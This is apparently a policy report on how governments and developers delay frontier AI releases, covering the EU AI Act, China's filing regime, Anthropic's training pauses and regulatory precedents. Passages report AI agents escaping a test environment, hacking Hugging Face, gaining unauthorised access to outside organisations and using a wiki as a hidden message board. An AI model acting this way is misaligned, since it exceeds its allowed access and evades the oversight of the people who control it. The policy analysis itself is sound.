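Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not given the institute pre-release access. Cooperation later improved, although for part of 2026 the institute had to contend with the US government's request that American developers test in the United States first.

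Where the institute does get access, developers often act on what it finds. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. This is a good result for a body with no legal power over the company. But advice about safeguards is the easiest kind to take, since a developer can usually patch a filter without moving its launch date. Examples of developers publicly postponing a launch for weeks over the institute's concerns are much harder to find.

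A capable tester can therefore get many problems fixed without any power to compel developers. The British record provides much less evidence about what happens when the only remedy is to delay a release.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, whose main provisions took effect in January 2026, does not provide for government testing of models. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time it releases a new frontier model, a report on that model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers.

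SB 53 has some influence over releases because it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promises to hold back a model that has a certain ability, California can fine the developer for releasing it anyway. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons. The risk of a fine also gives the developer a reason to promise very little.

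Companies do change such promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

New York's RAISE Act nearly went further than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for fines and for an injunction, which could have delayed a release if the attorney general had learned of the danger in time.

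Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow SB 53 much more closely. The amended act has no such ban. Hochul publicly argued for the changes on the grounds that the two states should have a common standard, and technology companies had lobbied against the original bill. Legislators probably dropped the ban as part of that wider bargain. The ban was also easy to criticize, because it left the courts to decide which risks were unreasonable, so a developer couldn't have been sure before a launch that it was legal.

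Illinois's SB 315 was apparently still pending when Khan wrote in June. OpenAI supports all three measures and says they share requirements. It wants to build a federal law on them, with published frameworks, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, none of which would let an official stop a release.

| | OpenAI's plan | UK institute | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
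| Who tests the model | CAISI | The institute, if the developer agrees | The developer | The developer |
| What the public learns | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Whatever the institute and the developer publish | The developer's framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

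### When developers delay their own models

All these designs leave the decision to wait with the developer, so a lot depends on how developers use it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out his case for slowing down and disclosed that Anthropic had held back its own work at three different stages:

- It put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training.
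- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it did more tests and strengthened its monitoring.

News reports sometimes confused the pause in releases with the delay in pretraining. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, as the Associated Press made clear in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Johnson described a six-week delay in releasing a model, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, focused on the pause in releases.

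Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety and security. They will fix software vulnerabilities, build restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, clean up training data and replace outside software with Anthropic's own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report.

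The conditions for ending the holds are loose. Pretraining will start in January if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and later if it isn't. General releases will resume when the filters are good enough for more capable models. Press accounts mention no score that the filters have to reach, and without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has met its standard or lowered it. Independent evaluators from SecureBio, Accenture and METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do) may be able to tell, because Anthropic has given them what it calls "employee-like access".

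#### How much did Anthropic give up?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which it expects to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. It also kept selling its existing models. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed, although share prices move for many reasons.

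METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, Anthropic could match its old pace even if it stopped work completely for six weeks in every twelve, and the actual delay is much milder than that.

Anthropic took an even smaller step on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. He called the shorter wait an experiment, but it shows how far even a company that wants a legal minimum will go while its competitors don't have to wait.

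Anthropic had also paused earlier, during the summer, when it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing or pausing some work, but that neither was stopping.

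In October Amodei also cited a four-month delay to Mythos, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the original restriction, but the White House opposed wider access for part of that time, so the delay's length is weaker evidence of what the company would have done on its own.

#### Can governments rely on this?

These delays are better evidence for voluntary restraint than a written promise, because Anthropic gave up time and moved staff. It also acted at stages that most release rules don't cover.

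Amodei believes such examples spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff could plausibly improve safety this way, but the evidence is mainly Amodei's own experience. OpenAI does say it has slowed or stopped work for safety reasons, and it now requires an alignment evaluation before wider internal use of its Astra model.

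Critics object to giving one company this much responsibility. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with doing the right thing sometimes, but not always, even when this hurts the company, and considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate" for what it is trying to build. If he is right, other companies could copy Anthropic's practices and still be unsafe.

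Competition can discourage even a well-intentioned company from delaying a release. A developer that waits bears all the losses from the delay, while the public gets most of the benefit, and a rival can use the time to catch up. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its old promise to stop. This may help explain why Amodei wants a law that would let the government block or reverse releases, which would bind his competitors as well.

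## How do the European Union and China escalate concerns about a model?

Officials in both the European Union and China can legally keep an AI model from the public. In the EU, a developer may release a frontier model without asking permission, so officials who are worried about it have to step in to stop it. In China, a company may not offer a generative AI service to the public until the internet regulator accepts its filing. The Chinese rule is stricter, but reviewers check mainly for forbidden content and much less for the hacking abilities that alarmed American officials in 2026.

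### Notice and a safety report in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July law amending the AI Act, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the main powers over frontier models. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the changes and shows none in the articles on information requests, evaluations and recalls.

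The process starts with the developer, which under Article 52 must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should often hear about a model before it is finished, but notification doesn't start a waiting period. The developer can argue that its model is exceptionally harmless for its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which the US Commerce Secretary could not do under the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

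Most developers meet their other duties by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

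A signatory writes a framework that divides each serious risk into measurable tiers and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, partly because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

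The Code imposes a duty to delay that covers internal use as well as release, but the developer makes the judgement itself, using criteria it wrote. California's SB 53 has the same weakness. The Code is somewhat stricter because the developer's framework must match the state of the art and the Commission can question the developer's reasoning.

The developer sends that reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a document called a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also include the test results, with at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. The report is due by the day of the launch. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith.

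If the developer of the invented model Heron launched it on 1 September 2026, the full report could arrive as late as 22 September. The interim report has to justify the launch but doesn't have to include the test results. The AI Office might therefore not learn about the seven break-ins until three weeks after customers got the model.

An American developer may also have to withhold some information. The Code allows redactions required by the national security laws that apply to a developer, and these could cover Heron's score on the classified American benchmark.

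Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadline is two days after they learn that a model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A breach includes a model copying its own parameters outside the developer's control.

### From a suspicion to a recall

The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, before any incident occurs. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (Article 90), and a simple majority of its members can issue the alert. The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to use its powers to investigate. It can also act without an alert.

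The AI Office prefers to start with conversation. In guidance on its new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers when those aren't enough. There are three main formal steps:

1. The Commission can demand documents and other information under Article 91. It sets the deadline, and it can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.
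2. The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can do this when the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
3. The Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Article 93 contains this power.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, lets the Commission demand that evaluators get the model's parameters, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which keeps the test questions secret.

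Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall doesn't mention an evaluation, and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article oddly makes these stronger measures easier to request. A court would probably still expect good evidence, because EU institutions have to act proportionately.

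The Commission "requests" these measures, but a developer that ignores a request faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer could keep selling the model in the meantime, and might decide that the sales were worth the fine. It could also ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court can also increase it.

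A developer can avoid a formal order by promising to fix the problem. The Commission may then make the promise legally binding and close the matter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's dealings with the White House in June ended similarly, except that no public decision recorded what either company was required to do.

### Can the Commission stop a model before it reaches the market?

According to its own procedural rules, the Commission can stop a launch in an emergency. Article 5(3) of the July regulation allows urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The ordinary steps do not delay a release while officials deliberate.

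An interim measure requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also has to find that the developer appears to have broken the Act, so an alarming test result alone would not be enough. But developers have a general duty to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission could argue that launching Heron with weak filters would breach that duty. That argument would be much harder to make if the developer had good filters and had followed the Code closely, although following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

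The regulation sets no maximum length for an interim measure. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days, whereas a developer in Europe would have to go to court or persuade the Commission to lift the measure.

This power may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, which is secondary law that fills in the details of an act passed by the European Parliament and the member states. The regulation cites two clauses of the AI Act that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that a power to stop a launch is more than a procedural detail. It could also argue that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer can have infringed little of the Act before launch.

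The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, and that some duties, such as notification, clearly apply before launch. Both positions are reasonable. Developers at least had notice of the power, because it appeared in the March draft, which PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) described. The final text gave them another week to answer preliminary findings but kept the interim measures.

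### What the Commission has done since August

In May, the European Commission couldn't get access to Claude Mythos Preview, despite several meetings with Anthropic. A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its powers began, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Some questions concerned copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies not yet talking to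 the AI Office informally, so they were partly a way to open contact.

On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' use of an Austrian wiki as a message board. Agents are AI systems that act on their own over many steps. The Commission would not say when it had received the report. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the testing was part of a formal evaluation under Article 92 or an arrangement the companies had agreed to. Either way, European officials had much better access than in May.

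The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in public in connection with particular incidents. When Regnier gave this warning, the Commission had not begun a recall.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. Two incidents from the summer prompted the requests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found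 that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its exemption for testing before a model reaches the market could exclude at least the case of the agent that escaped from a test. If the exemption applies, the Commission's powers are weakest when a developer knows least about its model. Otherwise, the Commission can also ask about internal use.

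The Commission has therefore moved quickly through the early stages of escalation, but by early December it had not announced any order to restrict or recall a frontier model. Its powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge how willing it would be to stop a popular product. It also has less leverage over some older models, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

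The Omnibus has also given the Commission sole authority over AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The first category presumably includes ChatGPT and Claude. For these products, the Commission can carry out inspections, accept binding commitments, and impose fines and recurring penalties. In October it proposed detailed procedures for such cases, and it plans to adopt them by the end of the year.

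### Delays that developers chose

Developers have often released products later in Europe than elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in more than 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU about two months later.

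These delays had more to do with privacy law and general regulatory uncertainty than with the AI Act's safety duties for frontier models, which began only in August 2025. Public statements by developers that those duties made them postpone a European launch are hard to find, but companies have little reason to make them, and a delay can have several causes. Europe's limited access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 is a poor example of a delay caused by the duties, because Anthropic was restricting the model everywhere and the White House opposed wider access.

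### China's filing before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China, but not to those that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials interpret that phrase broadly enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

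The provider first tests its model against a government-backed technical standard. It then gives the CAC's provincial office a safety report, a description of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and usually try the model themselves. They can send the application back for changes. When they are satisfied, they pass it to the national CAC in Beijing, which does its own review and issues a filing number.

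China's higher authority sees every successful application, including those that raised no concerns, whereas EU officials pass a case up only when they have a concern. The Chinese system is less likely to miss a case through a junior official's failure to report it, but its senior reviewers have to spend time on many ordinary chatbots.

In Chinese administrative law, "filing" normally means giving officials a record of something. Here it works as an approval requirement, because a provider can't lawfully launch its service without a filing number. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually only has to register with the provincial office.

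The Interim Measures set no deadline for the full review. Older rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing, which is a separate and simpler procedure. Chinese lawyers commonly tell clients to allow three to six months for a model. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company in Hangzhou had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation. It asked other companies what might have gone wrong, changed the model and passed the second time, after months of work.

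The largest companies got approval faster at first. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023, let a limited group try it, and opened it to the public on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect.

The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and passed 600 that autumn. The CAC lists the services it accepts but not those it rejects, so these figures are little help in estimating how often it refuses or how many companies give up.

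#### What the reviewers test

The technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes subversion of state power, damage to the national image, terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard with much the same approach replaced the document in November 2025.

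The 2024 standard requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. It may also refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions in a separate test. These include questions about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by having its model avoid politics altogether.

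The review therefore covers much more than political censorship, but it gives political content a lot of weight and dangerous capabilities very little. The standard did advise providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these abilities. Chinese government advisers have since discussed such dangers at greater length in voluntary frameworks.

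Heron might well pass, because its ability to break into a bank's network isn't among the 31 risks and a question-and-answer test wouldn't reveal it. A much weaker chatbot could fail for giving the wrong answer about Tiananmen Square. Officials in Beijing have wide discretion and could still stop Heron if they learned about the break-ins, but the filing doesn't require anyone to look for them.

#### Open-weight models

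In China, companies must file if they offer a service to the public. A Chinese developer that only posts its model's parameters for download generally doesn't have to, which helps explain how Chinese companies can publish open-weight models so quickly. A company that uses those parameters to run a public chatbot in China must file. Under the 2024 standard, such companies were also supposed to build only on models that the authorities had already accepted, which ruled out most foreign ones.

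Many Chinese developers both run a public chatbot and publish their model's parameters, so they train the model with the review in mind. Anyone who downloads the model can undo much of that training. The review controls what people in China can conveniently use, but does little to limit what the model can do abroad.

The EU's rules treat an open-weight release as putting a model on the market, and the duties for systemic risk still apply. Under the Code, the developer must judge the risks acceptable before publishing the parameters. The Commission could fine the developer for seriously misjudging them, but a recall would not retrieve copies already downloaded. An interim measure before release is the only formal step that could prevent the harm.

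### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An alert, an incident, missing information or the Commission's own concern | A company's plan to offer a generative AI service to the public |
| Who decides | The developer decides on release; the Commission can intervene | The provincial CAC office, then the national CAC |
| Clock | No waiting period before launch | No fixed deadline for the full review; often three to six months |
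| When officials do nothing | The model may ship | The service must wait |
| Appeal | The EU courts | General administrative law, with no special appeal in the Interim Measures |

National governments in the EU have less influence than the table might suggest. The AI Office consults their representatives on the AI Board before an evaluation, but the Board can't veto a measure against a model. Nor can a single government use these powers to make the Commission act. In China, a provincial office can stop an application by itself, though it can't give the final approval.

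Regulators in both systems can also act after launch. The CAC can order a provider to stop generating illegal content and, in serious cases, can have the service suspended. It has been far more willing than the Commission to remove products. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that had skipped the filing. Most were small products far from the frontier, so the campaign shows the CAC's reach but is weaker evidence of how it would treat a dangerous model from a major company.

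A European official who acts on Heron after 1 September has to justify taking it away from paying customers. In China, Heron would still be waiting to be released, and its developer may never learn whether the delay was due to a dangerous ability, a politically sensitive answer about history or slow processing.

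## What have delay powers done in other industries?

For decades, American officials have used legal powers to delay foreign takeovers, mergers, drugs and aircraft. The laws behind these powers settle questions that the 2026 holds on AI models left open, such as how long officials have to decide and what happens if they do nothing.

| Power | Clock | When time runs out | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
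| Foreign investment review | 45 days, up to 45 more, then 15 for the president | Nothing blocks the deal, but the buyer has no protection from later action | The president |
| Merger review | 30 days, and 30 more after the companies answer a request for documents | The companies may merge | Usually a court |
| Human drug trials | 30 days | The trial may begin | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
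| Drug approval | A target of six or ten months | The drug must wait | The FDA |
| Aircraft certification | No fixed limit | The aircraft must wait | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |

### Foreign investment and the restarted clock

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) checks whether foreign investments in American businesses threaten national security. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and White House offices are permanent members.

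Most filings are voluntary, as is submitting an AI model under the June order, but companies have a stronger reason to file than AI developers have to submit models. Once the committee has cleared a deal, neither it nor the president can normally reopen the case. If the companies don't file, the committee can examine the deal even after it closes, and the president can make the buyer sell. The June order gives developers who submit a model no similar protection.

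A full filing, called a notice, starts a 45-day review. If officials need more time, they can open an investigation of up to 45 days, which they can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If they still have concerns that no conditions would resolve, they can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Few cases get that far, according to CFIUS figures, which count a deal again each time the parties refile it.

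| Stage | Notices in 2025 | Notices from 2016 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 207 | 2,263 |
| Investigation | 114 (55%) | 1,261 (56%) |
| Withdrawal during the investigation | 58 (28%) | 536 (24%) |
| Presidential decision | 2 (1%) | 9 (0.4%) |

The president made only nine decisions in ten years, but the power to make them also affects what companies accept earlier in the process. In 2025 the committee closed 15 cases by attaching security conditions. Companies abandoned another ten deals, some for commercial reasons and others because they couldn't agree on conditions with officials.

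The deadline is also less strict than it looks, because companies can withdraw a notice and refile it, which starts a new 45-day review. In 2025, companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. The share of notices that companies withdrew and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). Companies go along with this because the alternative may be a referral to the president with advice to block the deal. A deadline usually doesn't protect a company that expects a refusal, because that company would rather have more time than an answer.

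Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel involved both a refiling and a referral to the president, the top tier of review. The companies refiled in September 2024, which moved the decision past the November election. The committee then failed to agree and passed the case to President Biden, who blocked the deal on 3 January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the deal in June, on conditions that gave the government a veto over some company decisions. The security questions had hardly changed in those five months. Referring a case to the president makes one identifiable person responsible for the decision, but it also makes the result depend on who is president.

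Officials tend to use all the time they have. Half of the cases that closed during the review stage in 2025 took 45 days or more, and cases that went to investigation took a median of 91 days. If AI testers do the same, reviews with a 30-day limit will usually take the full 30 days, even for a harmless model.

Those figures leave out days when the committee's deadlines were paused. The deadlines pause if Congress fails to fund the government, and companies have to wait. Funding lapses paused cases from 2025 for more than 120 days in total. One lapse affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, but it paused every case. Under OpenAI's plan for AI testing, a developer could instead release its model if the testers missed their deadline.

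### Mergers and the cost of inaction

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department (DOJ), and normally wait 30 days before completing it. Within that period, one of the agencies can issue a *second request*, a demand for more documents and data. The companies can't merge until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. After that, they may go ahead unless the agency acts to block the deal. Because the second waiting period starts only after the companies comply, they delay their own deal if they hand over documents slowly. A review period for AI models would need the same safeguard against stalling.

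Every company that files a deal faces a short wait, but very few face the longer one that comes with a second request. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report*, named after the 1976 act that created the system, covers 1,944 deals in fiscal year 2025 that could have received a second request. The agencies started an initial investigation into about 9.7% of them and issued 41 second requests, or 2.1%. The share receiving second requests stayed between 1.6% and 3.0% throughout the previous decade.

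If an agency still objects, it normally has to persuade a court to stop the merger. In August 2025 the FTC challenged a purchase that would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a certain heart device. It won an injunction, and the companies dropped the purchase. The FTC lost another case, over coatings for medical devices, but the companies had already agreed to sell part of a business to answer its objections. The two agencies acted against 18 deals that year and started contested lawsuits over only five. In the others, the companies dropped the deal, changed it or agreed to a settlement.

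As with foreign investment, companies often agree to wait longer than the law requires. A buyer can withdraw its filing and resubmit it to give officials another 30 days, and companies under investigation commonly promise not to merge for some weeks after they have complied with officials' requests. They would rather negotiate than face a lawsuit. The law firm Akin (2026) reports that investigations have been getting shorter in 2026 and credits the administration's efforts to speed them up. How long a company waits depends a good deal on official policy as well as on the statute.

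Congress created the waiting period because mergers were so hard to undo. Before 1976, companies often merged before officials could examine the effects. Years of litigation followed, and even when an agency proved that a merger was illegal, courts often refused to break up the new company, so the harm to consumers could continue indefinitely. The waiting period is a fairly close precedent for delaying open-weight models, which officials can stop only before release.

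### Drug trials and drug approval

The FDA uses two opposite defaults. Before a company tests a new drug on people, it must send the agency its animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trial may begin.

The FDA can impose a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way, if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. A partial hold stops only some of the work, such as tests at higher doses.

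The FDA has to act to stop a clinical trial, but once it imposes a hold, the trial can't proceed until the agency says so. The company has to show that it has fixed the problem, and the FDA must respond within 30 days of receiving a complete answer to its objections. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would instead lapse unless the Commerce Secretary renewed it, even if the developer had fixed nothing.

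The director of the FDA division that reviews the drug normally decides whether to put a trial on hold, and the company can appeal to more senior officials. No politician has to be involved. Leaving politicians out is easier for the FDA than it would be for CAISSI, because a hold on a trial rarely affects a product that people already use.

Selling the drug requires the FDA's approval, and a lack of response from the agency never counts as approval. In the 1980s patients and companies complained bitterly about how long this took. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to decide on 90% of applications by fixed deadlines. The target is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For standard drugs it was 12 months at first and later ten. The average review time fell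 from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has studied whether the FDA made more mistakes when it was rushing to meet its deadlines. He and two co-authors published their first study in March 2008, and the FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter's corrected figures appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the data could matter a lot. Carpenter admitted omitting four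 or five warnings but said the FDA's list had also missed many.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested the idea more thoroughly, starting with the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it fell to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, approvals clustered around the twelfth month until 1997. When the deadline moved to ten months, the cluster moved too, although the drop after the new deadline was less clear.

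That is strong evidence that deadlines affect when regulators decide. The evidence on safety comes from 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. The researchers compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved earlier or later, accounting for the disease, the company's experience, the year, the drug's priority and the number of existing similar drugs.

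| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others |
|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.27 times as high |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high |
| Removal of some dosage forms from sale | 1.54 times as high, not statistically significant |

Approval just before a deadline was also associated with more safety alerts. But the estimates are imprecise because serious problems are rare, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The standard errors in the study imply a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 9 for black box warnings.

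The FDA doesn't choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline, so something other than the deadline could explain the pattern. For example, difficult drugs might take longer to review and also cause more problems later. But the comparison group included drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline, and those were presumably even more difficult. The researchers also matched drugs with similar characteristics and got broadly similar results.

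Their explanation concerns the last weeks of a review, when officials consult outside advisers and write the label that warns doctors about side effects. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having to rush this work. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. The evidence that the FDA skipped committees most often just before a deadline was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of two statistical models.

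The FDA's side never accepted the finding. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study had clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 study, so the critics had a stake in the answer. But they had been partly right about the earlier data, and with so few withdrawals, a cleaner dataset could easily weaken the result.

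Rushing may do harm even without an official deadline, another study suggests. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. About 15% of approvals came in December, roughly 80% more than in an average month, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. The FDA replied that December now accounts for only about 12% of its approvals of entirely new drugs. Before the 1992 law, almost 40% of approvals had come in December.

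The FDA's reply suggests that formal deadlines broke up an older end-of-year rush. Removing deadlines for AI testers would therefore not guarantee unhurried decisions, since they would still have holidays, budgets and launch dates to consider. Deadlines probably made the FDA's decisions somewhat less accurate, though this has not been proven. Carpenter and colleagues accept that faster access to drugs may have been worth it.

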